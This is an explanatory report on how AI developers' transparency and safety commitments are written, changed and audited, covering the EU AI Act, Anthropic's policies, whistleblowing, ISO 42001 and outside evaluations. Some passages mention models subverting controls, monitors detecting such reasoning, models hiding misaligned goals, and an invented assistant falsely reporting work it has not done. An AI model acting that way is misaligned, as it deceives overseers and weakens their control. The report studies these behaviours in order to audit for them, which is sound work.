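The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The law firm Cobalt says the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

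The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how companies can meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the law. The code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones, which makes it unusually easy for an auditor to tell what signatories must do.

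The code requires two kinds of mark on most images, sound and video. The first is metadata (information attached to the file) with a digital signature that reveals tampering. People can lose the metadata by taking a screenshot, so the second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text has no place for metadata and needs only a watermark, which could be a slight statistical preference for certain words. Very short text is exempt because it has too few words for this, but anything over 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark, even though it may be less reliable than in a long document.

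Signatories must also provide a tool that detects their marks, normally for free. They may limit the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results can be misleading. An outsider could test a company's marks by generating 500 images, cropping and compressing them, and counting how many the tool still detects.

If a check finds no marks in a picture, that proves little about where the picture came from. Someone may have removed the marks, or the picture may come from another company's system. Forensic methods look for signs of AI in unmarked content, but Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

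By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section for organisations that publish AI-generated content, which covers labels on deepfakes and some published text. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, but the legal duty still applies to systems they offer in the EU.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

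The broadest regular measure of what developers disclose is an index that university researchers have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and energy, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use, including the system prompt and the detection of AI-generated content. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, using an AI agent to search for information and checking its findings by hand.

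The companies in the index scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people used their models after release.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but companies may not have become that much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed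 the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gains as much from disclosing its water consumption as from disclosing its system prompt. xAI tied for last even though it was one of the few developers to publish its prompts. The index also rewards disclosure without establishing that the information is true, so a published prompt that omits an instruction in current use could still earn the point.

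The scores are a year old and apply to models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which both companies have since replaced. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* noted that xAI had shared nothing about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. xAI has published safety results for several models since Grok 3, so it would probably score higher today.

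## Who inside the company must answer for the commitments?

xAI copied its system prompts to a public page by hand, and the copy seems to have fallen out of date. A promise like this can easily lapse if keeping it is nobody's job. Companies can guard against this by naming a responsible person, having the board review the results, giving staff a safe way to report breaches, recording incidents, and setting rules for changing the text. Anthropic has published rules on all five, and it also keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments.

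### The officer and the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) assigns the main responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer oversees the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and handles reports of breaches. Jared Kaplan held the position in December 2025. When the officer is named, an auditor knows whom to interview and whose approval to look for in the records.

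However, the officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides what unclear wording means. If a deadline is ambiguous, the officer responsible for meeting it can decide that the company met it. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by letting staff report a breach to an executive who does not work under the officer, and by sending any complaint about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

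The board has limited say over individual decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. The chief executive and the officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The Joint Commitment would add an independent board committee to review its safety controls.

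### How staff report a breach

Employees may be the first to learn that their company has broken a promise. At Anthropic, they can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the report and the findings, and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on the reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate.

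An auditor could compare these records. If an employee reported a missed test in May, for example, the next quarterly update should mention it. Anthropic must tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public, so the public might never hear about the missed test. California's law adds legal duties on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

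Anthropic published its policy on these reports in December 2025. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unpublished policies covered other misconduct. The promises about honesty and engagement are in Claude's constitution, so an employee who thought Anthropic was breaking one would apparently have had to use a procedure outsiders couldn't read. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

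A written policy is weak evidence that reporting is safe. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so this does not show that companies punish most people who report internally, but it is a good reason to ask how often retaliation happens. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, and the rate of retaliation.

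Contracts can also stop employees from speaking out. Anthropic promises not to let non-disparagement clauses stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist. A former employee can check this promise by reading their own contract.

### Anthropic's list of commitments

Anthropic launched its list in November 2024 as part of its Transparency Hub website. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that it detailed 72 promises. Anthropic named eight outside documents as their sources, including the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and an accord on elections signed in Munich. The entries in the July 2026 version refer to nine such documents. The current number of promises depends on how they are counted, because a single entry can describe a dozen activities. The July 2026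 version does not cover the Joint Commitment, which came two months later.

The list covers five subjects: risk assessment, cybersecurity and privacy, public awareness, effects on society, and safeguards against particular abuses such as election interference. For each, Anthropic describes what it does, often with links, and names the related outside documents. It does not match the evidence to the clause it is supposed to satisfy, so an auditor has to find the clause, in the G7 code for example, and decide whether the activity is enough. Anthropic says the page shows how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but does not mark which ones it has already met.

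| Entry | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A system card for each new model family | The published cards | Yes, by comparing them with the releases |
| A Risk Report every three to six months | The published reports | Yes for the dates, but not for redacted passages |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Anthropic's statement that it holds one | Yes, by asking for the certificate and its scope |
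| A system prompt that tells Claude when its training data ends | The published prompts | Yes, if the published prompt is the one in use |
| An anonymous channel for reporting breaches | A description, and a published policy | Its existence, but not whether staff trust it |
| Two-party controls on access to models | A description | Only with access to the company's systems |
| Testing methods that Anthropic "may employ" | The names of some outside testers | No, because leaving one out would break nothing |

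In enforcement figures on another page of the hub, Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Outsiders can't confirm that number, and there is no target to compare it with. The list has no entry on honesty or engagement, though it links to the constitution.

The summaries can also overstate what the documents require. According to the list, Risk Reports are "subject to review by independent external parties". The Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model above a certain capability and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review. In other cases, Anthropic says it will "work toward" the practice. An auditor would therefore have to treat the policy as the commitment and use the list as a guide to it.

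Reporting under the G7 code does not always provide a second source either. When Anthropic (2025) answered the OECD's questionnaire about the code, it referred readers to its own hub for many answers. This saves work, but it gives outsiders no new information for checking the hub.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to keep a comparable list of their outside pledges, but their safety frameworks cover some of the same duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies, including those of all four. It also found rules for updating the policy in 12, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

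They differ more in what they publish about staff reports. The scores below, out of 10, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | What it has published about staff reports | Score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety policy, since December 2025 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | A full policy on raising concerns, since October 2024 | 4.8 |
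| Google DeepMind | The code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet | 4.9 |
| Meta | A code of conduct, a reporting line and a harassment policy | 2.2 |
| xAI | Survey answers about a policy that is not public | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI even though OpenAI had published much more. OpenAI got full marks for making its policy accessible but only 3 for the range of people it protects, where Google got 10. Anthropic got 0 for accessibility because it had not yet published its policy when the institute scored it, so it would probably do better now. All five companies scored below half marks.

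Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recalls the row in July 2024 over OpenAI non-disclosure agreements so restrictive that employees seemed to need permission to speak to the authorities, and asks how much of the whistleblowing policy OpenAI published afterwards was public relations. The policy is still useful because employees can hold OpenAI to its text, whatever the company's reasons for publishing it.

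### ISO/IEC 42001

Several developers have had an outside body certify part of their governance under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines that an organisation uses to manage its AI.

The organisation must document which activities the system covers, its AI policy and objectives, how it assesses and reduces risks, and how its AI could affect people and society. It must also keep records of staff competence, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of problems. An annex lists 38 controls, including a process for staff to report concerns. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and gives its reasons for leaving out the others.

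Certification works roughly as follows:

1. The organisation hires a certification body, preferably one that a national accreditation authority has approved. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the competence and independence of these bodies.
2. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready.
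3. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows its documents.
4. People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
5. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online guide, they always look at internal audits, corrections and changes, and pay special attention to new AI systems. A serious incident can lead to an extra audit.

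CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and America, names Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. It does not name Meta or xAI. A certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope, so Google Cloud's certificate may not extend to the teams at Google DeepMind that train its models.

CEPA also notes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate. Suppose Example AI, the invented company with the honesty clause, holds a certificate. The clause allows 12 false reports in a quarterly sample of 2,000, but this spring's sample has 60, or 3%. Staff log the failure, find a likely cause, tell management and start work on a correction. In the summer, the certification auditors find the sample, log, minutes and plan in order. Example AI keeps its certificate because its management system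 has worked as it should, even though its assistant has broken the promise by a wide margin.

If Example AI had ignored the 60 violations, it might have lost the certificate, so certification puts some pressure on companies to deal with failures. But the standard would also have let the company set its limit at 5%, and the same result would then have been within the limit.

### Changing a commitment

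In its first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that a short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Because Anthropic published its reason, outsiders can argue about whether the revision was a sensible correction or whether the company doubled the deadline because it had missed it.

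Keeping a policy's original text is sometimes worse than changing it. Anthropic's first policy called for testing with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but the company found that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. If it had been unable to change the policy, it would have had to break the promise repeatedly or pretend to keep it. A company that expects to be unable to revise its commitments may also promise very little.

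*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends revision, noting that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But people make plans around promises even when they come with a warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic because of a promise to pause could not get back the years spent working there.

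A company can have a plausible reason for each change to its commitments, yet make nearly all the changes in its own favor. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, describes a trend of developers weakening their commitments as the profit incentive grows. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about the largest companies.

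In April 2026, Anthropic tightened its policy by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it loosened a rule on internal openness. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to read the complete Risk Reports, but Anthropic now has to show them only to a minimum of 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly redacted version. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

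Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and record the differences. Its website also lists marked-up copies showing the exact changes in several small revisions, but none for the 2024 and 2026 rewrites, where readers would need them most.

The policy has no notice period, so Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

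The commitments list is easier to change without anyone noticing. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that in March 2025 the Midas Project found that the White House commitments of 2023 had disappeared from the list. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reports that Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section on them. They were back on the list by August, when Anthropic named the same eight documents as in November 2024, so comparing only those two versions would not reveal the removal.

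Archives still show some changes. In the 2024 list, Anthropic said it did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In the 2026 version, it says customers can opt out of training. Anthropic announced new consumer terms in 2025, but the current list does not mention the earlier, stronger promise.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) stated that the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. People could dispute what counts as substantially the same, but a company could not claim that the condition had been met just because it no longer wanted to keep a promise.

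Under a workable rule, a company could add a safeguard immediately but would have to wait 30 days before weakening one, as with any change to Example AI's honesty clause. It would publish its reason and a marked-up copy, and say whether it had missed the old requirement or expected to. Anthropic already has a mild version of the last idea for its published safety goals, which it will "strive to avoid" lowering simply because it can't achieve them.

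A thirty-day notice period could be too long in an emergency, for instance if a required test was leaking dangerous information. The board could then approve an immediate change and publish the reason afterwards. The notice period would give employees and customers a month to object before a weaker promise took effect, though it would not stop a company determined to make the change.

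## Who writes these standards, and how?

A company's board can approve changes to its safety policy without consulting anyone outside the company. Other standards go through committees, public consultations, or closed meetings between companies and a government. How a standard is drafted affects how precise it is, whether outsiders can find out why a clause was weakened, and whether any developer agrees to follow it.

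| Route and example | Who takes part | What the public sees before the final text | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company revises its own document (Anthropic's safety policy) | Executives, staff and any outsiders they consult | Often nothing | The company; at Anthropic, the board |
| A formal standards body writes a standard (ISO/IEC 42001) | Experts from companies, governments, universities and other groups | Varies, but committees do much of the work out of public view | The body's members, normally by consensus |
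| A public authority runs an open process (the EU code for general-purpose AI) | Independent chairs, with comments from developers, researchers, civil society and governments | Full drafts, with reasons for many of the changes | The EU's AI Office and a board of member states assess it, and each developer decides whether to sign |
| Companies negotiate in private with a government or convenor (the Joint Commitment) | The parties and whoever they invite | Usually nothing | The parties that sign |

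A company that writes its own standard knows its systems best and can revise the document quickly, but it is also the party the document is supposed to restrain. A privately negotiated standard has the advantage that the companies bound by it have already agreed to it. The Joint Commitment had six signatures on the day it appeared, but outsiders don't know which stronger clauses, if any, the companies turned down.

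Formal standards bodies have more members to satisfy. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. He warns that legislators are handing decisions to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the industry they write rules for. Reaching consensus is also slow, and the technology may change before the members agree. These standards still matter because a law can refer to one and make it mandatory in practice.

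### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The AI Office, which oversees these duties for the European Commission, appointed independent experts to write the code. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, severe-risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The first group's work applied to ordinary general-purpose models, while the other three dealt only with the most advanced ones.

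A public consultation brought in 427 submissions by September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and developers had a separate workshop with the drafters in October. The first draft came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment. They sent 354 responses to that draft and 336 to the second, which was open for comment until mid-January. A third draft followed in March 2025. The law set a deadline of early May, but the Commission published the final text on 10 July, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025).

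Participants could comment, but the chairs decided the wording. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy think tank, Küsters complained that large American technology companies had influenced the text and that it might merely legitimise what they already did. The developers' separate workshops don't prove this. The published drafts are better evidence, because anyone can compare the clauses that became weaker with what the companies had asked for.

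The code also lost its proposed key performance indicators, which would have made it much easier to check. The European Commission's second draft included indicators such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft had none, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final text. They said some people had read the indicators in the governance section as compulsory, which they had not intended, and that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

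Comments made other rules stricter. The second draft required developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least 12 months. Several participants called this too short, and the chairs raised it to 36.

### Four versions of one requirement

The rule on outside testing before release changed in every version. "Severe risk" in the table stands for the code's term "systemic risk".

| Version | What outsiders must assess before release | When the company may do without them |
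|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The model, through "sufficient independent expert testing" | No exception in the clause itself |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only severe risks for which the company cannot show that the model adds nothing to the danger from models already on sale, or lacks the expertise to assess them itself | It searches in good faith and finds no qualified assessor |
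| Third draft, March 2025 | All the severe risks that the company has identified | The model is as safe as a suitable earlier one, or the search fails |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same risks, but only through tests of the model | Much the same |

The European Commission's first draft did not define "sufficient" testing. The chairs listed open questions under the clause, including when outside assessment might be unnecessary and who would count as an appropriate assessor in such a young industry.

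Some participants wanted a stricter rule, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Developers said there were too few qualified assessors and that assessments could be onerous and unnecessary. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would effectively need permission to release a model. In response, the chairs limited the requirement to particular cases and made clear that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

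The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the exception much harder to use. Under the second draft, a company could offer "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk. The third draft required it to compare the model with a specific one already on the market, and the new model could not score higher on tests of the relevant capabilities. In return, the rule would not apply until November 2025, and developers could refuse an assessor who would not protect their trade secrets, even if that left them with no assessor.

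Neither side was satisfied. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, welcomed the tighter exception but said the code's safeguards overall had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, citing a narrower range of risks and apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers. On the other side, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that outside assessment should be optional. It cites the shortage of experts and a passage of the AI Act that lets developers choose between internal and external testing.

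The paper's suggested wording would encourage outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and the company could find a qualified assessor. The second draft had joined the first two conditions with "or" rather than "and". Under the paper's wording, a large developer with its own experts would never meet the conditions, however dangerous its model.

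The final text kept the requirement but narrowed the outsiders' task. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the requirement as an answer to longstanding concerns. In the third draft, outsiders assessed the risks, which could include reviewing the company's reasoning about how an attack might happen. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final version of this part of the code, they only evaluate the model. The second draft's list of qualifications also included safeguards for independence, such as conflict-of-interest policies. The final list covers expertise, security and confidentiality, though evaluators must still be "independent". The chairs explained their changes to this rule in the second and third drafts, but their public statement on the final text doesn't mention the rule.

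An assessor could check whether outside evaluators tested a given model. If none did, the company should be able to show that it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The assessor should also ask what terms the company offered, because a company that pays too little or demands too much secrecy could search for a month and find nobody. That company would then only have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

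### Promises to an AI system

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, covers what a company tells its models, whereas most rules on honesty cover what a model tells people. Developers often test models by placing them in invented situations, so a model that received a genuine offer from its developer, such as a reward for revealing that its goals differ from the company's, might reasonably take it for another test. Forethought wrote the draft for an imaginary company called MAGMA and describes it as a rough research note.

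The policy's main idea is a pair of tags that mark a statement as trustworthy. MAGMA promises not to lie intentionally to a model in any text between the tags. Only designated staff may use them, and filters remove them from users' messages. The promise has two exceptions. The text a model first learns from may contain false statements between the tags, since it may include public discussion of the policy. MAGMA may also put false statements between the tags to test a model that has to withstand any input, but only if it has trained that model not to trust the tags.

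The promises differ in how firmly they bind the company:

| Promise | Strength | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Not to lie intentionally between the tags | Firm, with two exceptions | Whether the tagged statements were true |
| To log every authorised use and publish a report each quarter | Firm | Whether the reports appear and the log is complete |
| To keep the weights of every deployed model, so that compensation remains possible | Firm, unless the model asks otherwise | Whether the files exist |
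| To train models not to confuse the tags with similar text | An effort | How often a model falls for an imitation |
| To compensate models for harm they suffer by helping the company | An intention, with details to follow | Nothing yet |

The log is unusually easy to audit because the tags are fixed strings of characters. An auditor could search the model's stored inputs for them and check that every use appears in the log. The auditor would need to know the tags, which MAGMA might keep secret from the public to prevent misuse. Determining whether a false statement was a lie is harder and would probably require messages between the staff who wrote it.

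The strengths in the table are based on the wording of each promise. According to the preamble, the policy distinguishes levels of commitment and sets out what it would take to change each part. But Forethought acknowledges in a note that it has not written these rules, and strongly recommends that any real policy include them. Without them, MAGMA could withdraw its firmest promise at any time. This would be a particular problem because a model that learned the policy in May might still trust the tags after the company changed the policy in July.

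### A neutral auditor for government contracts

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a proposal by someone who has since left Google DeepMind. It would apply to AI that a company supplies to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. It would require a human to exercise appropriate control over each use of force, and would bar governments from using the AI on bulk data to profile people they have no individual reason to investigate.

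Under the proposal, a "mutually agreed neutral auditor" verifies whether government customers comply, but the framework doesn't name one. Presumably the company and the customer must both accept the choice, so either could veto a strict candidate, and there is no procedure for resolving a deadlock. A firmer clause would let an outside body appoint the auditor if the two sides had not agreed within, say, 30 days. It would also specify what the auditor may see and who receives the findings.

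Several other duties are easier to check. The company must be able to suspend a customer's service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. If a customer obstructs monitoring or an audit, the company must cut off the AI within 15 days unless the customer restores access. Licences are required for models on systems with no outside connection, and must expire after 12 months.

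The rule on human control is much less definite. The framework forbids systems that work too fast for genuine human judgement but doesn't set a minimum time per decision. The proposal deliberately leaves military procedures to the military, and a single minimum would not suit every weapon. A review body of seven senior employees would weigh the time per decision, the number of reviewers and the quality of their information. But if a system sent one officer 200 possible targets an hour, leaving 18 seconds for each, two competent review bodies could disagree about whether that was enough time.

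The review body can't block a contract. If it finds a violation, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to go ahead anyway, and must explain why in writing. The company's AI staff receive an annual report on how often this happened. Staff must also get 30 days' notice before anyone weakens or dissolves the body, along with a list of its unresolved findings. These disclosures could make it awkward for leaders to ignore the body, but the public would not receive the report. The body's deliberations would also be legally privileged, so the company could show a court the records that helped its case and withhold the rest.

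The author's notes are a rare record of how someone prepares for a private negotiation. The sales side received two of the seven seats, and a limit on delays was meant to reduce its objections. Some less important clauses were meant to be "negotiated away", such as the right to take a dispute to the board of Google's parent company. Someone who saw only a signed agreement could not tell whether a missing clause had been a bargaining chip or a serious safeguard.

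### Standards without adopters

Anyone can publish a standard. *Establishing the Standard for the Duty of Care in AI*, the website of a project called AIDuty.org, presents ADS-2026, a framework of "verifiable requirements" for AI developers. Its sample requirement has several features of an auditable commitment. Every automated response must carry a cryptographic signature that identifies the AI agent, with a threshold of 100% compliance on public interfaces. An engineer could test this in an afternoon, but ordinary users would not learn from a signature in the technical part of a message that they were talking to a machine.

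The website marks this requirement as "proposed". The consultation is open, and the project is still recruiting its first working group. Its only listed pilot, a service for managing intellectual property, has a compliance score of 82%. No leading developer is known to have adopted ADS-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised to follow it, so either could fail every requirement without breaking a promise. Before judging a company against any standard, an auditor should check whether the company has said it accepts the standard, and which version and products that statement covers.

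### Precise rules and broad duties

A precise rule is easier to test but can soon go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. When the Act passed, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold, but the code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The chairs had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If the threshold doesn't change, the rule will cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

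Broad duties stay relevant longer than specific ones. The code often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and that requirement will still apply when today's tests are obsolete. But assessors may disagree about what the state of the art is, and the companies they assess do much of the work that defines it. If all of those companies tested badly, poor testing could count as state of the art.

Schiff describes a related problem with rules about procedures. A requirement to hold a safety review is easier to verify than a limit on false statements, but a company can meet it without learning anything from the review.

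Drafters can put a lasting duty in the main text and the current test in an annex that is easier to revise. In Example AI's honesty clause, the duty not to claim work that the logs contradict could stand for years, while the 1% limit and the sample of 2,000 could change as the assistant improved. The third draft of the EU code took a similar approach to some governance duties, which a company could meet by following named international standards, as long as these had not become obsolete.

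Someone still has to keep the annex up to date. The chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between and immediate changes only in rare emergencies. AI can change a lot in two years, but more frequent changes to the code would give companies less time to prepare and make results harder to compare from year to year.

Whoever controls the annex can also weaken the duty without editing the main text. When a company changes a test, as xAI did with its honesty test, a simple safeguard would be to run the old and new versions on the same model before switching, and to publish both results.

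## How can an outsider check whether a commitment is kept?

Anyone can check whether a company published a report by its deadline. But finding out how often a model misleads people, or whether managers followed their own release policy, usually takes an audit with access to private records. Outside evaluators have only recently begun to get that access at the leading AI developers.

### The steps of an audit

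The auditor first sets the criteria: the text, the version in force, the products and dates it covers, and the result that counts as a pass. Example AI, the invented company, specifies most of these in its honesty clause, but real companies rarely do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not normally make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, so the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature.

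Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes an audit in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. One is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use, which a single attempt would disprove. Another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The claim has to specify a minimum detection rate before anyone can judge whether it holds, because a monitor might detect such reasoning nine times in ten or one time in ten.

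The criteria also need to cover the right systems. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that an accurate audit of one system can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may run dozens of models and versions, and the auditor may see only the one that behaves best. Changing a filter, a tool or the system prompt can alter how the same model behaves. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but complete it in pieces when it runs as an agent.

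Next, the company and the auditor agree on what the auditor may see, whom the auditor may interview, who draws the sample and what the auditor may publish. Publication terms are best settled before the work starts, because the company has more reason to restrict publication once the auditor has found something embarrassing. Any access the company refuses is also worth recording. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

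The auditor then collects behavioural and documentary evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the model does in tests or real conversations. Documentary evidence includes logs, policies, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Behavioural evidence alone may not be enough to settle a question. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it relied mainly on tests through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based this judgement on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

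Documents can fill some of these gaps. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report using five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But documents show what someone wrote, which may differ from what the developer does.

An auditor therefore tests the evidence by comparing one kind with another. To find false statements, an auditor of Example AI would take a reply in which the assistant reports saving a file and look for the save in the log. The auditor should also look for missing conversations by picking entries from the raw logs and checking that those conversations appear in the list from which the sample came.

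An outside check may support only part of a developer's claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the August report with a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little chance of reaching the second conclusion.

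### Corrections, the report and its expiry date

Before publishing, the auditor lets the company correct factual errors. Suppose the auditor finds 14 false reports in Example AI's sample of 2,000, and the company shows that in three of them the log had recorded the action under another name. The count falls to 11, which changes the result from a fail to a pass. The corrections may be right, but the company will dispute only the replies marked as violations and won't point out any the auditor missed, so such corrections almost always lower the violation rate. A fair procedure would also recheck some of the replies that passed.

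Readers can judge the effect of corrections if they can see both the original and the corrected version. METR (2026) published its original review of the February Risk Report and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. METR had also revised an earlier review, from 2025, several times as it obtained more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation.

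The report should give the criteria, the assessors' access, the method, the result and the main assumptions, and say whether the company removed anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend a full version for the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version for the public. METR puts a short statement about redactions at the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

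That report also gave an assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Brundage and colleagues argue that every finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The finding that Example AI met its limit in the spring quarter stays true, but it is no longer a guide to the current assistant if the company replaces the model, gives it new tools or rewrites its system prompt. A finding about the board's procedures could reasonably last longer.

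### Four AI Assurance Levels

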